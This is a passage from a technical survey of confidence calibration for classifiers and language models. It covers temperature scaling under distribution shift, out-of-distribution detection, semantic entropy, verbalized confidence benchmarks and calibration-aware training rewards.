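But 505 of the 520 prompts concerned crime and none were safe, so false alarms had almost no effect on the fit. The fit gave a temperature of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025 for crime. At this temperature, a typical safe text, with a logit of about −3.3, got a probability of about 0.3, well above the threshold, and the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. When Górski and colleagues refitted the same classifier on a mixture of safe and harmful texts, it flagged only 5.5% of the safe ones, but F1 on the new prompts fell back to 0.50.

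The temperatures may account for less of the improvement than it appears. Dividing a yes-or-no logit by a positive number doesn't change how the inputs rank, so a suitable threshold alone could produce the same decisions. Thresholds alone reached an F1 of 0.60. The reported thresholds are all multiples of 0.025, so the rest of the gain may come from a search too coarse to find very low thresholds.

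### Recalibrating without new labels

If only unlabelled data from the new setting are available, the user has to assume that something stayed the same. One such assumption is label shift, where the classes become more or less common but each class looks as it did before. By Bayes' rule, the user can then multiply each class's predicted probability by the class's new frequency divided by its old one, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

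Suppose half the texts in the calibration set are harmful, but only 10% of the texts seen in use are, and a calibrated classifier gives a text a 0.80 probability of being harmful. The correction multiplies each class's probability by that class's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the calibration set. This gives 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 for harmful and 0.20 × 1.8 = 0.36 for safe, so the corrected probability of harm is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. The correction changes the most probable class from harmful to safe, which no temperature can do.

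The user can estimate the new frequency without labels. If the classifier flags 80% of harmful texts and 10% of safe ones in the calibration set, and flags 17% of the new texts, the harmful share π satisfies

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.17,

which gives π = 0.10. The estimate fails if harmful texts have also changed in style, as they did for the Polish classifier, because the classifier would no longer catch 80% of them.

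Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but a given input has the same chance of belonging to each class as before. A temperature fitted before the shift can still be wrong afterwards. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 3 on all photographs and is right on 90% of those taken by day and 60% of those taken at night. A calibration set of 90 day and 10 night photographs gives an accuracy of 87% and a temperature of 1.58. If half the photographs in use are taken at night, accuracy is 75% and the correct temperature is 2.73.

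The remedy is to weight each calibration example by how much more or less common its kind of input has become. Night photographs went from 10% to 50% of inputs, so each gets a weight of 5, and each day photograph gets a weight of 0.56. The weighted accuracy is 0.75, and minimizing the weighted NLL gives the right temperature. In practice, the user has to estimate the weights, for instance by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The result is noisy because the ten night photographs carry half the total weight. Weighting cannot correct for the shift if the calibration set contains no night photographs.

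Another approach brings in an outside model. Li, Zhao and colleagues, whose work on CLIP came up earlier, assume covariate shift with unchanged classes and estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images. They warn that a temperature tuned on labelled data from the old setting often fails to transfer. Their method works in three steps:

1. Run both the classifier and CLIP on the new images, and choose the temperature for CLIP that brings its probabilities closest to the classifier's.
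2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Estimate the classifier's accuracy from how well its own probabilities agree with this average.

The accuracy estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method. The fitted temperature applies to CLIP, so it does not recalibrate the classifier. A user could still set the classifier's temperature by expectation consistency, choosing the value that makes its average confidence match the estimated accuracy. Any error in the estimate would carry over into the average confidence.

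### Confidence far from the training data

For one common type of network, very unfamiliar inputs can produce confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The proof is by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The argument has three steps:

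1. While no unit switches between its two states, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The possible combinations of states divide the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.
2. Multiply an input by a growing number α, which moves it straight away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually stays in one of them.
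3. In that last region, each logit is α times a slope, plus a constant. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of all the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 1.

For example, suppose that the logits in the last region are 0.5α + 1 for cat and 0.3α + 2 for dog. The gap is 0.2α − 1:

| α | Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
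| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 99 | nearly 1 | 0.99995 |

A higher temperature only delays the rise in confidence, because the gap between the logits grows without limit while the temperature stays fixed. ODIN does not help either, because its first step changes the input in a way that raises confidence further.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or similar units. It does not cover transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. It also requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in the same region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. The theorem holds for almost every direction; the exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

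Hein and colleagues conclude that no method based on the classifier's outputs can recognize these inputs as OOD. This is true of the MSP at any temperature, but the theorem does not establish it for scores that use the overall level of the logits. If every logit has a negative slope in the last region, all the logits fall even as the gaps between them grow, so the maximum logit or the energy score would flag the input.

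The theorem does not directly apply to ordinary images either, because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they brought the scaled images back into the valid range, the confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of them. These images are valid inputs, but few users will encounter them.

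Confidence on real photographs from other datasets was too high but well below 1. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.95 on its own test images.

For everyday inputs, a bigger problem may be that a network can turn a familiar and an unfamiliar input into nearly the same features just before the last layer, which makes the outputs nearly the same too. *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that this overlap causes more failures of uncertainty estimation than overconfidence far from the data does.

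### Doubt between known classes

This kind of overlap is central to Li and colleagues' objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training doesn't require a network to learn features that its own classes don't need, as in the first section's example of an airplane and a cat-dog classifier. A low MSP indicates uncertainty about which known class to choose, and an input can be unfamiliar without causing that uncertainty.

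They demonstrated this by training a small network on CIFAR-10's cars and trucks. It confidently labelled photographs of dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them overlapped completely with its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. They also tested a larger network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats. A detector based on the distance between features separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54. Methods that use hidden features can therefore fail in the same way.

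The reverse confusion also occurs, as in the first section's test with ambiguous ImageNet photographs, where output-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues measured how often output-based scores accept OOD images. They tested 14 ImageNet models on new object classes, textures, and plants and animals from iNaturalist. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy, so the scores accepted most OOD images as familiar. On striped textures, all four scores did little better than chance.

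They found even higher rates for a language model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, FPR95 was 95% to 96% for all four scores. Random scores would give 95%, so the detectors did no better than chance. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, FPR95 was 83% to 88%.

The argument shows that output-based scores are not guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, not that they usually fail. Li and colleagues themselves describe the MSP as still highly competitive with more elaborate methods, and the benchmark results above support this. Unfamiliar images often lack the features of every known class, and confidence then falls even though training never required it to.

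Wide pretraining makes this more likely, because a network that has seen many kinds of image learns features beyond those its final classes need. On new object classes, the MSP's FPR95 was 83% for an 18-layer ResNet trained only on ImageNet and 56% for a very large vision transformer pretrained on images from the internet. Some of the benefit may arise because pretraining has made the test images familiar. Among 54 models, the MSP's AUROC was much higher for those pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet that supplied the photographs of new classes.

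Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the largest transformer's features, using labelled examples of both familiar and OOD images. Even this classifier's AUROC was below 95% on new object classes. They call the remaining shortfall irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features.

### Unfamiliar inputs or likely errors

Whether these failures matter depends on whether the user wants to detect unfamiliar inputs or errors. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and its classifier is right on 900 of the first 1,000 scans. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 1,000, while a perfect detector of errors would flag the 100 that the classifier got wrong. Most hospitals would prefer the error detector. The image-caption pairs are similar because the three possible answers still apply to them, so the language model may have been right about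 many of the pairs that a detector was supposed to reject.

Li and colleagues also argue that users should decide whether they want a model to cope with changed inputs or to flag them. Designers build image networks so that small changes, such as moving an object across the picture, have little effect on the output, but this makes those changes harder to detect from the output. Conversely, when Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, it detected most kinds of new object better, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

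The objection also applies to error detection when the input belongs to a new class. The dog that a classifier labels "truck" is both an error and an unfamiliar input, so the confidence is equally misleading whichever of the two a user wants to detect. Even when the classes stay the same, confidence may stop separating right answers from wrong ones, as it did for some of the encoders under heavy distortion. Anyone who expects a particular change, such as cloud or a new scanner, can check for this by labelling a sample of the changed inputs and measuring how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

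## Confidence estimates for language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A 20-token answer therefore has 20 softmax outputs, none of which is the probability that the answer is right.

Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, but that probability depends on the wording as well as the meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time, "The capital of France is Paris" 15% of the time and "Lyon" 5% of the time. The most likely text has a probability of only 0.5, although 95% of the model's answers mean the same thing. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. If every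 token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.08, even if both are equally likely to be right.

### Calibrated tokens and calibrated answers

A model has next-token calibration if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7 come next 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, study semantic calibration, which concerns the meaning of whole answers. A model has it if, among the questions where its most common answer, however worded, makes up 70% of its responses, that answer is right 70% of the time.

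A language model can be well calibrated over tokens but poorly calibrated over facts, because most tokens are routine. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.95. Of these, 900 are routine words, and 873 of them are right. The other 100 are names and dates, and 77 of them are right. In total, 950 of the 1,000 tokens are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is overconfident by 0.18 on the names and dates. This problem does not arise in a multiple-choice test, because the whole answer is a single token, the letter of the chosen option.

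Common ways to estimate confidence in an answer differ in cost and in the access they need:

| Source of confidence | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One run | Token probabilities |
| A number stated by the model | One run, a few more tokens | Text only |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Often 10 to 50 runs, plus sorting by meaning | Text only, with random sampling |
| Agreement across prompts | One run per prompt | Text only |

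### Token probabilities

For a multiple-choice question, the user applies the softmax to only the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D. The model then works like an ordinary four-class classifier. Yes-or-no questions work the same way, once the user has combined the spellings of each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes".

These probabilities are often too high in models trained to follow instructions. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 such models whether one variable directly causes another, and compared the answers with six published causal graphs from medicine, ecology and industry. Token-based confidence was frequently close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured ECEs between 0.058 and 0.335 for four models on multiple-choice questions. Plaut,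 Nguyen and Trinh found that overconfident probabilities can still rank answers well.

Users of commercial models cannot always get token probabilities. The reference for OpenAI's main programming interface lists an option to return their logarithms, but support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom sampling temperature. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user got log probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list when the answer also had to follow a fixed format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user's request worked with GPT-5.4 but failed with GPT-5.4-mini. Anyone who builds a system on these probabilities may therefore lose them when changing models.

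### Confidence stated in words

A prompt can ask the model for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer is correct. This method works with any interface. The model generates the number as text, so it need not be related to the token probabilities, and it can depend on how the prompt describes the task.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models this way on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. These are some of the scores, averaged over three runs:

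| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Part of the spread reflects how many questions each model got right. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, answered 70.5% correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had almost the same Brier score, so the volunteer's confidences must have matched the answers better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every question, and was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and book wording. The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they usually gave a confidence of 25% but guessed correctly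 more often than that.

Results are much worse on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. The model stated a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 entries, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or because the statement was defective. The model solved nine of the other 87, with computer-checked proofs:

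| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that comes from stating 0.5 every time. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. Among the 17 problems rated 0.75 or higher, the model solved 24%, compared with 7% of the rest, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have benefited from starting with those.

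Nine successes are too few for a precise AUROC, and the same argument solved some of the problems. Choosing problems by their estimated chance of success also favours those whose chance the model overestimates, so the model may be less overconfident on problems that someone else picks.

In both of these tests, each question has only one observed outcome, so the right probability is unknown. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid this problem by using artificial cases. A program draws the facts of a case, such as a paper under peer review, and determines the outcome from them. It then writes a memo that omits some of the facts. Dai and colleagues know the program's rules, so they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome given the memo. They score a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that probability to the one it reports.

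For one memo, the true chance of acceptance is 0.86. Reporting 0.95 gives a divergence of 0.06, and reporting 0.99 gives 0.25. Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 labelled memos to learn from in each test. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on loan defaults and on audits for hidden messages. Eight of the 16 were "decision models", a recent kind of commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and these provided most of the best combinations of price and accuracy.

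### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, any one of its answers is probably unreliable. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a score that ignores differences in wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
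2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model can do this by checking whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Compute the share of answers in each group, and take the entropy of these shares.

With shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the semantic entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). Here are two invented sets of ten answers:

| Answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
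| Capital of France: ten different sentences, all meaning Paris | 2.30 | 0 |
| Capital of Australia: "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times, "Melbourne" once | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The answers about France look less certain if different wordings count as different answers. But they all mean the same thing, so when answers are grouped by meaning, only those about Australia show any doubt. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that semantic entropy was consistently better than token-level confidence at detecting errors, on both short and long answers, and recommends the method as a safety check.

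Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. The score does not catch a mistake the model makes every time. If all ten answers were "Sydney", the semantic entropy would be zero.

A user who wants a probability instead of an entropy can take the share of samples in the largest group, which is 0.6 for Canberra. This estimate is noisy. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, its share in a sample of ten will typically fall between 45% and 75%. With the 50 samples per question that Nakkiran and colleagues used, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%, but sampling takes five times as much computation.

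### Agreement across prompts

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues asked each causal question in five ways, because repeating one prompt does not show whether the answer depends on how the user asked. The first prompt gave only the names of the two variables, and the second added their definitions. The others asked for brief reasoning, supplied five solved examples, or did both. The confidence in the majority answer is the share of prompts that produced it. If four prompts lead to "yes" and one to "no", the answer is "yes" with a confidence of 0.8.

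With five prompts and two possible answers, the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so it cannot make fine distinctions between cases. It also combines the effect of changing the prompt with randomness from sampling at a temperature of 1, which would have caused some disagreement even if all five prompts had been the same. Because some prompts contained more information than others, the test measured more than sensitivity to phrasing.

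On average, agreement across prompts was better calibrated than token probabilities or stated confidence, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among different models that received the same prompt was also better in both respects. But neither advantage was statistically significant after Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

The models' stated confidence was especially unreliable when they mistook indirect causes for direct ones. For example, exposure to a virus causes a positive test only indirectly, by causing an infection. The models called 40% of such indirect links direct, and in 81% of these errors they stated a confidence of at least 80%. All the models could make this mistake in response to every prompt, so agreement between their answers doesn't rule it out.

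### How pretraining can calibrate answers

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 became a standard reference for how this further training affects calibration. Jin and colleagues cite it for the observation that base models are often reasonably calibrated but frequently become overconfident after preference training.

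The calibration of base models over tokens is not surprising, since pretraining minimizes NLL on tokens. It is less obvious why they should be calibrated over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by asking how a miscalibrated model could lower its loss. Suppose that on many questions, 70% of a model's answers share one meaning, and that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could make every wording of that answer less likely, so that together they had a probability of 0.6, and scale up everything else. This would lower the average loss by

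0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

per question. They prove that a model's confidence in its most common meaning is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower the loss. If pretraining finds all the easy improvements, it should therefore produce semantic calibration.

But a model writes one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if the odds of ending up with a "Paris" answer are already available when it chooses the first token. It needs to represent only how likely it is to give each answer, not which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration in base models that answer directly. They do not expect it after reinforcement learning, which maximizes a reward instead of minimizing NLL, or when a model reasons step by step, because the final answer then depends on reasoning it has not yet written. The equivalence between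 calibration and loss has a full proof, but the claim that pretraining finds the easy improvements is an assumption with partial theoretical support.

### What later training and reasoning change

They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion parameters, which got far fewer questions right. Many instruction-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

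In one comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, calibration depended on the type of training after pretraining. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. This fine-tuning minimizes NLL, as pretraining does. A version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much less well calibrated.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. When Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many solutions to a school-level problem, the most common final answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples, which is the model's confidence, was well below 100%. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions give the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones, the confidence is 0.6, even though the most common answer is nearly certain to be correct. Instruction-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident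 on school-level problems, but overconfident on competition problems.

To test the explanation more directly, they trained a small add-on for each of several base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The more accurate this prediction was, the better calibrated the model tended to be. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a user could apply it before collecting any labels.

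Reinforcement learning need not damage calibration if the reward takes confidence into account. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual reward for mathematics and programming, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not depend on stated confidence, and models trained with it are often overconfident. An existing alternative subtracts a Brier penalty, which is (s − 1)² for a right answer with stated confidence s and s² for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer receives 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. Because the Brier score is proper, the model maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of being right.

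### The sampling temperature

Language models also have a sampling temperature, which serves a different purpose from the temperature fitted in temperature scaling. It divides the logits before the model picks each token at random, so it changes what the model writes. The fitted temperature changes only the probability a user attaches to an answer, and choosing it requires labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro note that users mostly adjust the sampling temperature by hand to get more or less varied text.

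In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) studied the best sampling temperature when a model can try a problem several times and needs only one success. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. For nearly every question, the chance of success had a single peak as the temperature varied. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives the same answer, so if that answer is right, raising the temperature can only lower the chance of success. If it is wrong, some randomness is necessary, but too much produces nonsense. The best temperature also depended on the number of attempts. These results do not depend on whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

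The sampling temperature affects confidence estimates based on repeated answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, 69% of its answers will be "yes", and at 2, 55% will be. At 0, all of them will be, so agreement carries no information. Using agreement as a probability therefore requires a fixed temperature. Nakkiran and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's own distribution.

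Raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single prediction, but Mattei and Loureiro point out that it can lower the entropy of whole texts. Suppose a model begins a reply with "Once" 90% of the time and continues with one of 100 equally likely stories. The other 10% of the time, it begins with "Sorry" and always gives the same refusal. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the share of refusals to 25% and leaves the stories equally likely. The entropy of the whole reply falls from 4.47 to 4.02 nats because more of the replies are identical.

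### Fitting temperatures to language models

For multiple-choice questions, a user can fit a temperature to the logits of the answer letters exactly as for an image classifier. The difficulty is that people use one language model for many tasks, and the temperature that suits one may not suit another. Jin and colleagues showed this with four models that had gone through preference training. They fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and written replies, and another on multiple-choice questions like those in the test. These are the ECEs on the test questions:

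| Model | No scaling | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on similar questions worked well for all four models, while the one fitted on Alpaca made two of them worse. This is a severe test because both the form and the subject of the answers changed.

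One response is to predict the temperature. Thermometer (Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small network, trained on several labelled tasks, to predict a temperature for a new task from unlabelled examples. Adaptive temperature scaling (Xie and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, so it can lower the confidence in a doubtful name without affecting the routine words around it. Both methods use the language model's internal features, so they are unsuitable for models available only through a text interface.

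Jin and colleagues change the model itself. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and constant, and trains the model by bilevel optimization, in which one optimization is nested inside another. The inner step trains the weights to minimize the usual loss under the current temperatures and constants. The outer step adjusts the temperatures and constants to raise the entropy of predictions on held-out inputs, which requires no labels. The method alternates between the two steps. Raising entropy suits overconfident models, but the outer objective alone doesn't measure whether confidence has fallen far enough.

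After training on Alpaca, CALM reduced ECE on the multiple-choice test to 0.105 for Llama-3.1 and 0.082 for Mistral-7B. Its ECE was lower than that of a temperature fitted on Alpaca for three of the four models. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, whereas a single temperature leaves accuracy unchanged. Results for Llama-3.1 and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs. When labelled questions of the right kind were available, ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models and used a tiny fraction of the computation.

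### Rescaling a stated probability

A confidence stated in words comes without logits, but a user can compute a substitute from the stated probability s. Its log-odds, ln[s/(1 − s)], equal the logit gap of a two-class classifier with that confidence. The user divides the log-odds by a temperature T and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a stated 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, which T = 2 reduces to 1.10, or a probability of 0.75. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so Afrin and Shihab first cap it at 0.999999.

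Temperature scaling never moves a stated probability from one side of 0.5 to the other, because a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, which no temperature can change. It therefore can't correct the stated probabilities for the 87 conjectures, which were all at least 0.5 although the model solved only a tenth of the problems. Platt's method can correct them because it also adds a constant to the log-odds.

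Afrin and Shihab tested how well these corrections transfer between tasks. Their models acted as judges, stating the probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight kinds of task that included mathematics, programming and summarization. They fitted each correction on one kind of task and applied it to another. For eight small judges, these are the average changes in Brier score, and the share of cases in which the correction made the score worse:

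| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 examples of the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 examples of the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling did better than Platt's method, which fits an extra parameter and so can more easily pick up features of one particular task. But even the best correction in the table did only slightly better than replacing every stated probability with 0.5, which would have lowered the judges' average Brier score by 0.164, from 0.414 to 0.25. A high temperature has almost the same effect, since it moves every probability close to 0.5.

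Applying a correction from another task was riskier for models whose confidence estimates were already better. With four newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a Platt correction from another task made the Brier score worse in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened (raised) the score by 0.052 on average, while a Platt correction fitted on 16 examples of the new task lowered the score by the same amount and never made it worse. Weighting the old examples to resemble the new task did not help, because the questions were so different that a simple text classifier could almost always identify which task they came from.

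Afrin and Shihab show that a judge calibrated on one task can be miscalibrated on another even when the judged answers are about equally accurate on both. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to half of the answers and 0.75 to the other half, and these probabilities are correct on the old task. On a new task the relation could be reversed, so that answers rated 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those rated 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error on the new one is 0.5. In their experiments, the difference in accuracy between tasks was only weakly related to how well a Platt correction transferred, and the relation almost vanished with answers from a second model.

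### Calibration and abstention

Better probabilities do not necessarily lead to better decisions about which answers to accept. Afrin and Shihab had each judge accept an answer if its confidence was at least 0.5 and abstain otherwise, with a fixed penalty for abstaining. A Platt correction fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5. The judges then accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average penalty per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling would have left all these decisions unchanged.

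Luo and colleagues argue that to make a model abstain well, one should train it for good ranking instead of good calibration. Their reward therefore weights each answer by how its stated confidence ranks within its batch. In a batch of four, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, from least to most confident. The reward adds the weight if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong, so a mistake made with the highest confidence is penalized about eight times as much as one made with the lowest.

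These weights come from the area under the risk-coverage curve, where an error near the top of the ranking raises the selective risk at almost every level of coverage. Luo and colleagues report that the method balances risk and coverage better than rewards for correctness or calibration do, on both familiar and new tasks. It requires retraining, so only people with access to the model's parameters can use it.
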